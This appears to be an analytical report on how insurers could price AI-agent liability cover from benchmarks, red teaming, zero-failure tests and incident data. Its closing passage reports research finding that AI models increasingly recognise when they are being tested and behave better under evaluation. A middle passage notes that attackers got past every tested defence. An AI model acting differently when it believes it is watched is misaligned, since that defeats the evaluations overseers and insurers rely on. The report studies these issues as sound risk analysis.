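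UL and IIHS could test products that stayed the same for years. IIHS's poor rating for the 1996 Chevrolet Blazer, for example, applied to models built from 1995 to 2004. But an AI vendor can replace the model behind its agent overnight, and the agent's owner can change its instructions the same day. UL began work on arc-fault requirements in 1994, and they did not take effect in the electrical code until 2002. An AI standard that took eight years would be out of date by the time it took effect, so AIUC revises AIUC-1 every quarter.

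AI only partly meets the second condition, repeatable tests. A tester can cheaply ask a chatbot thousands of questions and repeat them after every update, while each crash test destroys a car. But tuning a chatbot to the test questions may raise its score without improving its performance in real use, whereas a stronger door frame also helps in real crashes. An AI institute would have to keep some questions secret and replace them often.

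It would also have to choose tests that represent costly failures. IIHS bases its tests on kinds of crash that kill people, but developers design many AI benchmarks to show what a model can do. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned in June that current methods of evaluating models were not designed for underwriting (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). Gallagher Re earns money by arranging reinsurance, so it has an interest in better pricing tools.

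AI testing can be independent of the makers, but this is still uncommon. Insurers fund IIHS, and anyone can buy a car and test it without the carmaker's permission. An institute could test a public chatbot or a model sold online in the same way, but it would need a bank's cooperation to test the bank's internal agent. AI companies usually pay for their own certificates, as manufacturers came to do at UL. But insurers supported UL for 22 years before it relied on those fees, and by then it would have lost the trust of the insurers who used its mark if it had granted the mark too leniently.

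The largest gap for AI is in pooled loss data. IIHS could check its ratings against nationwide federal crash records, but insurers have no equivalent for AI. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents at NIST, modelled on the system aviation staff use to report safety problems. It calls this the cheapest of its four proposals and the one the others depend on.

An institute could start work without loss data. Merrill didn't need fire loss records to test whether asbestos paper burned. But it would be hard to show that the institute's tests predicted losses. The 2005 study of frontal ratings appeared ten years after IIHS introduced them, when the cars it covered were still on the road. The AI agents from the first round of tests would be out of use within ten years.

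The last condition, pressure from buyers, holds in some AI markets. A company buying an agent can demand a certificate, much as shops demanded the UL mark. But a bank's customers are unlikely to choose a bank by its chatbot's error rate, even if they could find it. Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply more than 80 percent of the models that businesses build on, so an institute could cover most of the market by testing a few models. However, those ratings would not show how well each business had configured its agent.

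### Proposals for an insurer-funded AI institute

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers and reinsurers form an industry research body for AI, similar to IIHS or IBHS, or support such research in some other way. Unlike IIHS, the new body would concentrate more on accumulation risk than on comparing products.

They suggest that researchers track the population of deployed agents, including the age of their models and the share certified against robust standards. They also suggest developing protocols that move work to another provider when one fails, firewalls that stop malicious instructions from spreading between companies, and circuit breakers that slow or isolate groups of agents that behave abnormally, much as stock exchanges halt trading.

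The case for sharing the cost is that no single insurer would get most of the benefit. In a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner has little reason to pay for the protection that a fire-resistant house gives its neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street has more. Trout's earlier *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a similar problem with AI safety research, whose costs come upfront and whose results also help companies that paid nothing. If one insurer spent $10 million on a protocol that prevented cascading failures, every competitor's losses would fall as well.

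Insurers may not agree to share the cost. IIHS can spread its budget over a huge car insurance market, whereas specialist AI insurers are small and collect little in premiums. The insurers with the most to lose from AI are probably the large ones with silent exposure in their cyber and liability policies, but many of them are adding AI exclusions, which give them much less reason to pay for making AI safer. Trout and colleagues recommend the body without naming founding members or a budget, and no group of insurers appears to have committed money to it.

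## How test results become a premium

No insurer-funded institute tests AI systems for the whole market, so each insurer has to set prices from whatever test results it can get. Tests can help estimate the frequency and severity of losses, but they leave several gaps that the insurer has to fill with its own judgement.

### Four kinds of test

Trout and colleagues describe four kinds of test that an underwriter could use.

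| Test | What the tester does | Number for the underwriter | Use in pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Gives many models the same standard questions | A score comparable across models | Sorting applicants |
| Performance evaluation | Gives one system the tasks it will meet in use | Failure rate | Frequency |
| Red teaming | Tries to make the system fail | Worst loss achieved | Severity |
| Chaos testing | Breaks part of a system on purpose | Share of faults that spread | Severity and accumulation |

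Benchmark scores are the least useful test results for setting a premium. Suppose one model answers 88 percent of a benchmark's factual questions correctly and another answers 80 percent. An underwriter might look more closely at an applicant that built its chatbot on the second model. But the underwriter can't tell from either score how likely a retailer's chatbot is to misstate the returns policy, because the benchmark has no questions about that policy and the testers ran the model without the retailer's documents and filters.

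A performance evaluation measures the retailer's own system. Its results can resemble an actuarial table, with a rate for each type of failure, but the rates come from simulated use instead of past claims. The underwriter needs a separate rate for each type because some failures cost more than others. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) bases its pricing model on these differences in cost.

Suppose a bank's fraud detector checks 100,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. A missed fraud costs $500 and a false alarm costs $10. On a cautious setting, the detector misses 50 frauds and wrongly flags 2,970 honest payments, for a total cost of $54,700. On a relaxed setting, it misses 100 frauds and wrongly flags 990 honest payments, for a total cost of $59,900. The relaxed setting makes about a third as many errors but costs more to insure.

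Red teaming helps show how much damage a failure could do. If testers attack a refund agent for two weeks and get at most $9,000 out of it, a loss of that size is possible, but a cleverer attacker might get $90,000. Trout and colleagues are therefore probably too generous in saying that red teaming "bounds the upper end of the severity distribution". An underwriter can rely on an upper bound only if something outside the model enforces it, such as a payment system that rejects refunds above $10,000.

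Chaos testing matters most when several agents work together. Engineers at Netflix, Amazon and Google pioneered the method by deliberately breaking parts of their own systems to see whether the rest would keep working. Suppose a travel company uses one agent to look up fares and another to book them. A tester corrupts the first agent's output 200 times, and the second agent books the wrong fare in 20 of those tests. If the lookup agent goes wrong 50 times a year, the underwriter can expect about five wrong bookings a year as a result.

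### The formula

Trout and colleagues combine these numbers in a schematic formula:

**Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)**

The expected loss for the year is the average cost of an incident (severity), multiplied by the chance of an incident each time someone uses the system (probability) and the amount of use (exposure). Sukrita Singh, an Oxford researcher who has worked with Munich Re's staff, breaks down claims costs the same way in a presentation on pricing, and notes that severity may not depend on how well the model performs. A wrong mortgage quote can cost the same whether the chatbot makes one such mistake a year or a thousand.

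Severity is hard to estimate because public incident databases rarely record what an incident cost. Insurers can borrow figures from similar losses that didn't involve AI, since a data leak costs much the same whether an employee or an agent caused it. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, uses past cyber losses to check whether its assumed costs are plausible. It doesn't use them to estimate how often agents fail, and it doesn't present its results as final rates.

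Ideally, insurers would measure exposure by counting conversations, transactions or calls to the model. They usually rely on revenue or headcount instead, which can be badly misleading. Of two companies with $50 million in revenue, one might use AI only to summarise internal documents while the other lets agents handle every customer complaint. Foundation model providers could supply usage data directly if clients agreed to share it.

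The system factor raises or lowers the price for features of the AI system that affect risk, such as whether it can make payments without approval. The sector factor reflects the industry in which the company uses the system. A mistake in financial advice can lead to regulatory action and lawsuits, while the same agent managing a shop's stock might only order too much. The accumulation loading raises the price to cover accumulation risk.

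The schematic formula leaves out the insurer's running costs. In ordinary ratemaking, an actuary adds claims-handling costs and fixed expenses to the expected losses, then divides by one minus the share of premium that goes to commissions, other variable expenses and profit. The actuary also adjusts for the deductible and the limit, because the insurer pays only the part of each loss between them. An insurer that used the formula as written, with only a profit margin in the denominator, would probably charge too little.

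### A premium from 5,000 clean tests

A hypothetical retailer wants liability cover for a customer-service agent that handles a million conversations a year. A tester gives the agent 5,000 realistic conversations, and it makes no mistakes.

An agent that passes 5,000 independent tests without a failure may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^5,000, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.06 percent. A higher rate would make the result even less likely, so the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is at most 0.06 percent.

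The shortcut for this calculation is called the rule of three. If a tester sees no failures in *n* tests, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand as a seminal discussion of the problem. They stressed that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

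The underwriter can now work out a premium:

1. A failure rate of 0.06 percent over a million conversations allows 600 failures.
2. If 1 percent of failures lead to a claim, there will be six claims.
3. If each claim costs $20,000, the expected loss is $120,000.
4. If 40 percent of the premium goes on costs and margin, the remaining 60 percent has to cover the $120,000, so the premium is $200,000.

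The system factor, sector factor and accumulation loading are all 1 here, and there is no deductible. The 40 percent might consist of 25 percent for commissions and staff, 10 percent for handling claims and 5 percent for profit. If the underwriter had used the schematic formula with only the 5 percent profit margin, the premium would be about $126,000. After paying the claims and spending 35 percent of the premium on the other costs, the insurer would lose about $38,000.

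Only the 0.06 percent comes from the test. The underwriter had to guess that 1 percent of failures become claims and that each claim costs $20,000. If 2 percent become claims, the premium doubles to $400,000, even though the agent is just as reliable. Most claims might also be tiny, like the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada owed.

The underwriter also made a cautious choice by using the upper bound. One common alternative treats every possible failure rate as equally likely before the test. After 5,000 tests without a failure, it gives an average estimate of about 0.02 percent, a third of the bound. The table shows how much this choice and the number of tests affect the price.

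| Evidence | Failure rate used | Expected failures | Expected loss | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 clean tests, upper bound | 0.06% | 600 | $120,000 | $200,000 |
| 5,000 clean tests, average estimate | 0.02% | 200 | $40,000 | $67,000 |
| 50,000 clean tests, upper bound | 0.006% | 60 | $12,000 | $20,000 |

An insurer that uses the upper bound will therefore lose business to one that uses the average estimate, unless the retailer pays for more tests. Another 45,000 clean tests would cut the retailer's premium by $180,000, but the extra tests might find a failure.

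### What clean tests can miss

Rarer failures take far more tests to rule out. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates that it takes 2,995 tests without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million tests. At 10 cents each, they would cost $300,000, more than the retailer's premium.

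Rare failures can still account for most of the expected loss. Suppose that once in a million conversations the retailer's agent sends its whole customer database to a stranger, which costs $2 million. The expected loss from that failure alone is $2 million a year, nearly 17 times the $120,000 in the example. A run of 5,000 tests has a 99.5 percent chance of missing it. A few thousand more would probably miss it too, so the insurer can instead protect itself with a policy limit or require that the agent have no access to the full database.

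The tester can also underestimate the number of different ways the system fails. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tries to bound the probability of failure types that have not yet appeared in testing. It tests its method on 4,961 recorded sessions with failures that were already classified, which makes it possible to calculate exactly how much a tester had missed. An older estimate uses the number of failure types seen exactly once. If 12 types appear once each in 3,000 sessions, the chance that the next session contains a new type is about 12 in 3,000, or 0.4 percent. An underwriter should therefore worry more about a test report full of one-off failures than about one in which the same three problems recur.

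Checking for several types of failure at once also weakens the result. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) addresses this problem for software that reads financial documents. If an underwriter wants 95 percent confidence about five types of failure together, one simple method is to require 99 percent confidence for each. After 5,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for each type then rises from 0.06 percent to about 0.09 percent.

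All these calculations assume the tests are independent. *Two Conformal Constructions* warns that shared authorship or "prompt lineage" can break this assumption. Suppose the tester wrote 50 questions and used software to reword each one 100 times. If the agent treats every rewording of a question alike, the tester has effectively run 50 tests, so the upper bound is about 6 percent instead of 0.06 percent.

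*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers the possibility that developers have already calibrated their system to pass. Suppose the retailer's agent fails three of 5,000 tests, the developers fix those three problems, and the agent then passes the same 5,000 tests. The second result shows that the fixes worked on those tests. To bound the failure rate in use, the tester needs 5,000 new tests and has to decide on that number before starting.

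### Why attacks are a poor guide to frequency

The retailer's 5,000 tests resembled ordinary customer conversations, unlike the adversarial simulations used for ElevenLabs' AIUC-1 certificate. AIUC says those simulations generate the "empirical risk profile" insurers need, but it hasn't said how many the agents failed.

AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani says in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that insurers can put red-team data on both frequency and severity directly into a pricing model. The podcast's host has invested in AIUC. Trout and colleagues instead use red teaming for severity and performance evaluations for frequency, which makes more sense because few customers are trying to break the system.

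AIUC's own figures illustrate the difference. Its other co-founder, Rune Kvist, says on the podcast that agents sometimes fail up to 25 percent of certain attacks in the first round of testing, and that the rate often drops by 90 percent after fixes, which leaves about 2.5 percent. That rate applies only to attacks, so multiplying it by all of the retailer's million conversations would overstate the number of failures, at 25,000 a year. If one conversation in 2,000 is an attack, the retailer would face 500 attacks and about 12 failures a year, and if one in 100 is an attack, it would have 250 failures.

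The underwriter therefore needs to know how often people attack the agent, which a red team can't measure. The retailer's logs might show this if the agent is already in use. The attack rate could jump if someone posts a successful trick online. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, cites a paper by Nicholas Carlini and others in which human attackers eventually got past every defence the researchers tested. So a low failure rate against last quarter's attacks could be out of date within weeks.

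### Rating schedules

Property insurers already use points to turn safety measures into prices. The Insurance Services Office scores communities from 0 to 105.5 points on how well they can put out fires. Its Fire Suppression Rating Schedule descends from one that fire insurers introduced in 1915. The fire department accounts for up to 50 points, the water supply for up to 40, emergency communications for up to 10, and work such as fire prevention for up to 5.5 more. A house in a town with a better score usually costs less to insure because a fire there is likely to do less damage before firefighters stop it.

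The office also runs the Building Code Effectiveness Grading Schedule, which uses more than 1,200 data points to score how well a community adopts and enforces up-to-date building codes. The score covers the community's rules and inspectors, so a community with an excellent grade can still contain a badly built house, just as a company with an ISO 42001 certificate can have a poor chatbot.

Trout and colleagues imagine a similar composite score for AI agents, based on how current an agent's guardrails are, how well the company monitors and governs it, and how it performed in stress tests. As evidence that the property schedules work, they cite a finding by the National Institute of Building Sciences that adopting updated building codes saves $11 for every $1 spent. That supports adopting the codes, but it doesn't show that insurers' scores predict losses.

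Setting the weights would be the hardest part of an AI schedule. Someone has to decide whether a groundedness filter is worth five points or 20, and there are too few claims to check the answer. Until there are enough, an insurer could simply lower the price by 10 percent for agents that need approval for large payments and raise it by 30 percent for financial services. For the retailer's agent, which needs approval, the system factor would be 0.9 and the sector factor 1, so the premium would fall from $200,000 to $180,000. A bank with the same agent and the same test results would pay $234,000.

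Insurers should not reward the same safeguard twice. If the tester ran the 5,000 conversations with a groundedness filter switched on, the failure rate already includes the filter's benefit, and a further discount for the filter would make the premium too low. The system factor should cover things the test could not measure, such as whether employees can shut the agent down at night.

### Accumulation loading

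An insurer can usually handle many small, unrelated losses. Suppose it has 1,000 clients, and each has a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss in any year. It can expect 10 claims a year, costing $10 million. If the losses are unrelated, the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is below 0.2 percent, so $20 million will nearly always be enough.

AI losses may not be so independent, because three providers supply more than 80 percent of the models that businesses build on. The largest must therefore supply at least about 27 percent. If the insurer's clients resemble the market, at least about 270 of the 1,000 depend on the same provider.

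Now suppose the 270 clients' losses all have the same cause. In any year there is a 1 percent chance that their provider releases a faulty update that costs each of them $1 million. The insurer's claims still average $10 million a year, but about one year in 100 it will pay roughly 277 claims totaling $277 million.

The insurer has to hold enough capital to survive that year. Setting aside another $257 million might cost it $25.7 million a year, if investors want an extra 10 percent for putting their money at risk. That is more than twice the expected claims. To cover both the claims and the cost of capital, the insurer would need an accumulation loading of about 3.6. The retailer's premium would rise from $200,000 to more than $700,000, even though its own agent had not changed. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of companies adopting AI, also includes an extra charge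 for severe losses. Its insurer multiplies its loss estimates by 2.95 to cover expected losses, stress losses, expenses and capital costs. That multiplier is an assumption of the simulation and was not observed in the market.

Few buyers would accept such a large loading, which helps explain why insurers rely on low limits and exclusions instead. If the insurer cut each client's limit to $100,000, the bad year would cost it about $28 million, and the clients would bear the rest of the losses.

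Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying foundation model, including hallucinations. This exclusion could remove much of the coverage a chatbot's owner wants, and it would be hard to enforce. If a retailer's chatbot invents a discount, the cause might be the model, the retailer's instructions or an outdated document. To find out, a claims handler might have to run the same question through the model alone, which requires logs that many companies don't keep.

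The risk is lower because providers run several families of models that fail in different ways and, according to Trout and colleagues, most application developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup is less useful when a model gives wrong answers than when it goes offline, because an outage is obvious but wrong answers may go unnoticed for weeks. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and withdrew it a week later after many users objected. A subtler fault, such as a tendency to misread dates in contracts, might take much longer to find.

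Reliance on the same three providers is only one way claims can accumulate. Three cloud companies supply about 60 percent of the computing that AI agents run on. A court ruling that makes companies liable for their chatbots' advice could increase claims from every client at once. Malicious instructions could also spread from agent to agent. Carrier Management (2025) reports a Geneva Association warning that faulty or malicious AI-generated code could cause "massive service disruption".

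Even within one company, errors can be related. Munich Re describes AI as systematic as well as probabilistic, because a system will keep making the same mistake. The retailer's 600 expected failures might be 600 unrelated mistakes, or the same wrong refund promise made 600 times and followed by a class action. In the second case, the policy wording affects the cost, because insurers often treat related errors as one loss with one deductible and one limit. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies specify whether similar hallucinations from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

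Trout and colleagues judge accumulation risk from AI to be low for now, or manageable through exclusions, but expect that to change quickly. AIUC would benefit if insurers agreed that they could manage this risk. But Trout and colleagues say that researchers have so far found most of the known vulnerabilities before criminals exploited them, and that attacks capable of disrupting agents everywhere have not yet caused a major loss. An insurer that left out the loading because of that record would be making the same mistake as a tester who takes 5,000 clean results to mean a failure rate of zero.

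### How Munich Re, AIUC and Armilla say they price

Munich Re has published the most about its method. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, underwriters first examine how a company built its model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data. They then use past performance data to estimate the likelihood that the model will underperform. The model's quality and "performance stability" determine the premium. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), a presentation by Munich Re's underwriting lead for AI in North America, adds that reviewers look at stress tests and at how performance varies over time and between subsets of the data.

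The stability of a model's accuracy can matter more than the average when pricing a performance warranty. Suppose two chatbots each average 95 percent accuracy, and each has a warranty that pays if monthly accuracy falls below 92 percent. The first chatbot's monthly accuracy has a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the second's has a standard deviation of three. If the variation follows a bell curve, the first will fall below the threshold about once in 740 months and the second about once in six. An underwriter who looked only at the average would charge the same premium for both warranties.

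Some of Munich Re's guarantees allow no errors. The podcast Data Science Conversations describes one that promised 100 percent accuracy in detecting solar panel faults. If an insurer pays for every missed fault, the premium has to cover all the expected errors, not just the chance of an unusually bad year.

Munich Re's staff have also published some of the mathematics. *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for estimating the chance that a model's numerical prediction will be wrong by more than a set amount. The method checks how often the model's errors exceed that amount on examples with known answers that the model didn't see in training. It doesn't assume that the errors follow a bell curve or any other particular pattern, and the paper proves that, on average, it doesn't underestimate the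 failure rate.

Suppose a model predicts the health of car batteries, and an error of more than five percentage points counts as a failure. A tester checks 1,000 batteries and finds 30 failures, or 3 percent. But 12 of the failures were among the 100 batteries from hot countries, and 18 were among the other 900. If 40 percent of the insured batteries will be in hot countries, the underwriter should weight the results to match, which gives an expected failure rate of 6 percent, twice the rate in the test.

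This reweighting corrects for covariate shift but not for concept drift, which could occur if a manufacturer altered its battery chemistry. The guarantee also holds only on average across possible sets of test data, so the estimate from any one set can be too low. The method applies to numerical predictions. A chatbot's answers are much harder to score, though Michael Berger of Munich Re told Computer Weekly that the company treats hallucinations as a kind of error it has insured since 2018.

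AIUC has said less about its calculations. Its founders said on the podcast that insurers can estimate what a failure found in red teaming would have cost, because they know what data leaks and court cases cost. Kvist agreed that certification costs companies five to six figures a year, separate from the premium. The founders also said that AIUC, as a managing general agent, would earn more when the insurers made a profit and less when claims were high, which gives it a reason not to set prices too low.

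Armilla says the least about how it calculates premiums. Armilla AI's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance* lists the company's insurers and the losses its policies cover, from hallucinations to property damage and regulatory fines, but gives no rates or formula. Armilla tests clients' models before offering cover, but it hasn't explained how a test result changes the price.

None of the three has disclosed what share of failures it expects to become claims, how much it adds for accumulation, or how much it charges when a test finds no failures. Some secrecy is normal, since competitors could copy a good pricing model and applicants could tune their systems to it. But without these figures, a company with two quotes can't tell whether the cheaper insurer has more trust in the company's agent or is guessing at a lower cost per claim.

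## Whether test scores predict insured losses

An insurer that prices AI cover from tests assumes that systems with better scores will cost it less in claims. Outsiders can't yet check this, because insurers keep private the scores they saw when they sold the policies, and none appears to have announced a paid AI claim. Trout and colleagues, who favour pricing from tests, treat the question as open. They expect insurers to learn "which evaluation methods are most predictive" during an early, labour-intensive period of frequent audits.

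A test score can predict insured losses only if it predicts how often the system fails in use and those failures lead to claims at a fairly steady rate. A test can measure the failure rate but not how often failures lead to claims.

### Why a test might beat a claims record

Trout and colleagues give two reasons to prefer tests to claims tables. The first is that a test examines one system, whereas a claims table averages over systems with different safeguards. Suppose one retailer's chatbot gets 0.1 percent of its answers wrong and another's gets 1 percent wrong. A claims table for "retail chatbots" would put both near 0.55 percent, and the first retailer would pay more than five times what it costs to insure.

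The second reason is that a test measures the current system. A customer who gets a wrong answer in early 2026 might sue that autumn and settle in 2028. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of building an AI agent, releasing it and learning from its use takes about eight months, compared with ten years for cars. By the time the insurer recorded the settlement, the company could have replaced its agent three times.

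These are good reasons to distrust claims tables, but they don't show that tests are accurate. Trout and colleagues offer one encouraging precedent, saying that by the 1970s insurers priced coverage for nuclear power plants "remarkably" accurately with very little data. But their paper gives no figures, and reactor accidents are so rare that a badly wrong premium could look right for decades.

In its *Response to Consultation*, AIUC told the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system) that an assessment of the foundation model alone "cannot establish" whether a bank's configured agent is under proper control. AIUC sells tests of configured agents, so it benefits from this claim, but the claim is probably right, because a model's benchmark score can't reflect a payment limit that the bank added later.

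### What cyber security ratings predicted

The nearest evidence comes from cyber insurance, where underwriters have also tried to replace missing claims data with technical measurements. Firms such as Bitsight scan companies' systems from the internet, without needing their cooperation, and sell a score for each company. For example, a company that leaves known software flaws unrepaired for months gets a lower score.

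The clearest numbers are in *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, an October 2022 analysis by Marsh McLennan, which owns the insurance broker Marsh. The analysis matched Bitsight's ratings to Marsh McLennan clients who had bought cyber insurance, covering 12,000 organisations and almost 16,000 company-years (one company observed for one year) between 2018 and 2021. It took each company's rating at the start of a year and counted the malicious attacks the company reported to its insurer during that year. There were roughly 375 incidents, a rate of 2.35 percent.

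Companies with the lowest ratings were 4.8 times as likely to have an incident as those with the highest. The last column of the table assumes, only for illustration, that 1.5 percent of the best-rated companies have an incident each year.

| Bitsight rating | Likelihood of an incident, against the best-rated group | Incidents a year per 1,000 companies, if the best-rated have 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1 | 15 |
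| 700–750 | 1.1 | 17 |
| 650–700 | 1.5 | 23 |
| 500–650 | 3.2 | 48 |
| 300–500 | 4.8 | 72 |

On these numbers, 93 percent of the worst-rated companies would still get through the year without an incident, but an insurer only needs to know that 1,000 such companies would produce about 72 incidents instead of 15. The difference between the top two groups is too small to justify much of a discount. As with crash ratings, the gap between the best and worst groups is more reliable than the differences between adjacent groups.

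Marsh McLennan strengthened its analysis by measuring the ratings before the incidents happened and by not giving Bitsight access to the claims. But its description of the method mentions no adjustment for a company's size or industry. Large companies probably attract more attacks and also have more machines for a scanner to find fault with, which could produce some of the correlation. The sample could also understate the effect, since insurers had presumably turned away some of the companies with the worst security.

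Marsh McLennan counted incidents but did not report what they cost. Some of these incidents were notices to an insurer that may never have led to a payment. A rating could therefore predict incidents well and losses badly if the best-protected companies were also the largest and suffered the most expensive attacks.

Both firms gain from a positive result, because Bitsight sells the ratings and Marsh earns money by arranging cyber cover. The paper advises companies to improve the measures Bitsight sells and then show them to insurers. It also says that the insurers who use Bitsight's data write more than half of the world's cyber premiums.

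Bitsight's overall rating ranked fifth among the 14 measures that correlated with incidents. One of its components, how quickly a company repairs known flaws, ranked higher than the rating itself because Bitsight had given the best components too little weight. Bitsight planned to use the results in revising its formula. Anyone who builds a composite score for AI agents will also have to choose weights, but won't have 375 incidents to correct them with.

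Other studies also find that scans help predict claims or breaches. Pocock and Poynter's *How broadening our use of cybersecurity data can help insurers* describes a 2024 Gallagher Re study as the largest yet published on such data. The study used a machine-learning model to compare companies' security at the time of underwriting with their later claims. Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon* (2024) adds that data on which outside suppliers a company depends on, such as its cloud provider, showed "strong predictive potential" beyond what other scans offered, though this was a first test. Bitsight, which sells security ratings, supplied scan data for the study and hosts a copy of the report. *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings*, from Bitsight's competitor SecurityScorecard, reports seven factors that predicted breaches in a study the company ran with Marsh McLennan.

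In one of Gallagher Re's results, customers of a certain email security gateway, a service that checks messages for threats, were unexpectedly more likely to make claims, according to Risk & Insurance's *Correlating Cybersecurity Details with Cyber Claims Provides Risk Insights*. The suggested explanation is that companies may have set the gateway up badly. A badly configured AI safety filter could mislead an insurer in the same way.

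### What questionnaire answers predicted

Applications for AI cover still rely heavily on questionnaires, so it also matters whether companies' own answers predict claims. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (Marsh McLennan, 2023) compared clients' answers to a long security questionnaire with American claims and notices from November 2020 to November 2021.

For each question, the analysts divided the incident rate among companies that answered no by the rate among those that answered yes. They called the result the "signal strength". A value of 2 means companies without the control had incidents twice as often, and a value of 1 means both groups had incidents at the same rate.

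| Control | Signal strength | Share of companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that automatically enforces secure settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Central management of administrator rights on employees' computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Repairing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Repairing critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |
| Multi-factor authentication for remote access, administrators and sensitive data together | 1.44 | Not given |

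The top result depends on a small group, since only 4 percent of companies lacked the control. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 companies, 40 would lack it. If 4 of those 40 and 17 of the other 960 had an incident, the signal strength would be about 5.6. If only 2 of the 40 had one, it would be 2.8. An underwriter should be wary of basing a price on so few cases, especially when the control ranked first among hundreds of questions, a few of which will look strong by chance.

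Multi-factor authentication, which insurers were treating as one of the most important controls, looked weak when the analysts took its three questions separately. The value was 1.25 for remote access, 0.85 for administrator accounts and 0.84 for sensitive data, so companies that answered yes to either of the last two questions had slightly more incidents than those that answered no. The link to fewer incidents was stronger, at 1.44, for companies that answered yes to all three. Marsh McLennan concludes that partial protection isn't enough. That is plausible, but companies that protect everything are probably also more careful in other ways.

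The results for software repairs point to the same problem. Fixing the most dangerous flaws within a week was less strongly associated with safety than fixing the less dangerous ones that fast. The less dangerous flaws are unlikely to cause more break-ins. A company that promptly fixes even those flaws probably has a good security team, which prevents incidents in many ways that the question doesn't cover. The analysts considered each control in isolation, so their method can't separate the control's effect from the team's.

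Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13 percent less likely to have a material cyber event. According to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), the analysis covered thousands of organisations, and those that ran red-team tests also did better. Rehearsing a response doesn't prevent a breach, so the drills probably identify companies that take security seriously.

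An insurer can use a company's answer about whether it holds drills to set prices, as long as companies don't know about it. Once a discount depends on drills, careless companies will hold them too, and the answer will no longer distinguish them from careful ones. AI certificates may face this problem sooner than cyber controls did, since firms sell them partly as a way to get insurance. The first companies to pay for a voluntary certificate are likely to be unusually careful, so their claims could be low even if the tests prevented nothing. The same certificate might predict much less once every vendor has one.

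Predictors can also fail when criminals change their methods. Ransomware attackers began to target all kinds of firms, no longer only those that process payments, according to slides shown to American insurance regulators in May 2024 (NAIC 2024). One insurance professional who had rebuilt an underwriting model after heavy ransomware losses in 2020 said the new model came "from my understanding and not from real data". Cyber insurers had by then been collecting claims for about two decades, far longer than AI insurers have.

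### AIUC's incident index

The closest thing to outcome data for AI is AIUC's incident index, which AIUC used to estimate that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent between 2023 and 2025. AIUC wanted an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. It averaged four measures of incidents and five measures of use, after setting each to 1 in its first year where it had data for 2023.

The incident measures are lawsuits involving generative AI, disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic about matters such as harmful content and banned accounts, and public reports in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile largely from news coverage. The usage measures are the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending on models, which AIUC counted twice. By 2025 the incident index was 3.8, about 20 percent of the usage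 index of 19.3.

AIUC checked whether this result depended on any one source. When it dropped each measure in turn, the 2025 ratio was between 11 and 31 percent of the 2023 ratio. When it dropped two measures at a time, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception, which left out both the public reports and the lawsuits, was partly due to missing data for 2023.

These checks can't correct a bias that several measures share. The appendix to Trout and colleagues' report lists quite a few:

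- Journalists report more AI incidents when the public is interested, but may stop covering them as they become routine. AIUC suspects that underreporting is by far the larger effect.
- OpenAI and Anthropic find more violations when they spend more on looking for them, and their figures include harms they prevented.
- Lawsuits depend on lawyers' interest as well as on harm, and the data mostly cover the United States.
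- Companies have reason to hide failures in their own business systems, so nobody knows how common those are.
- Most of the usage measures count consumers, while the insurers' clients are businesses.

Underreporting alone could make the fall in incidents look much larger than it was. If the incident index caught half as large a share of incidents in 2025 as in 2023, the true fall would be about 60 percent instead of 80.

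Only one comparison in the appendix takes incidents and use from the same company, and it shows much less improvement than the full index. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the number per message fell by only 12 percent. The full index fell by more than half per year on average. AIUC thinks better detection may explain the small decline, and it may be right, but an underwriter with only OpenAI's figures would see little evidence of improvement.

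A perfect incident index still wouldn't show that benchmark scores predict losses. Scores rose between 2023 and 2025 while the incident rate fell, and Trout and colleagues present both trends as signs that the technology is maturing. But almost anything that rose over those years would show the same correlation, and they accept that users may simply have learned where AI works. Testing whether scores predict losses would require comparing high-scoring and low-scoring systems in the same year. It would also require dollar amounts, because the index gives a lawsuit over a death the same weight as one over a refund.

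### Models that recognise a test

An AI model that behaves better when it recognises a test will get a score that overstates how well it behaves in use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that one model's rate of recognising tests rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent over a single training run.

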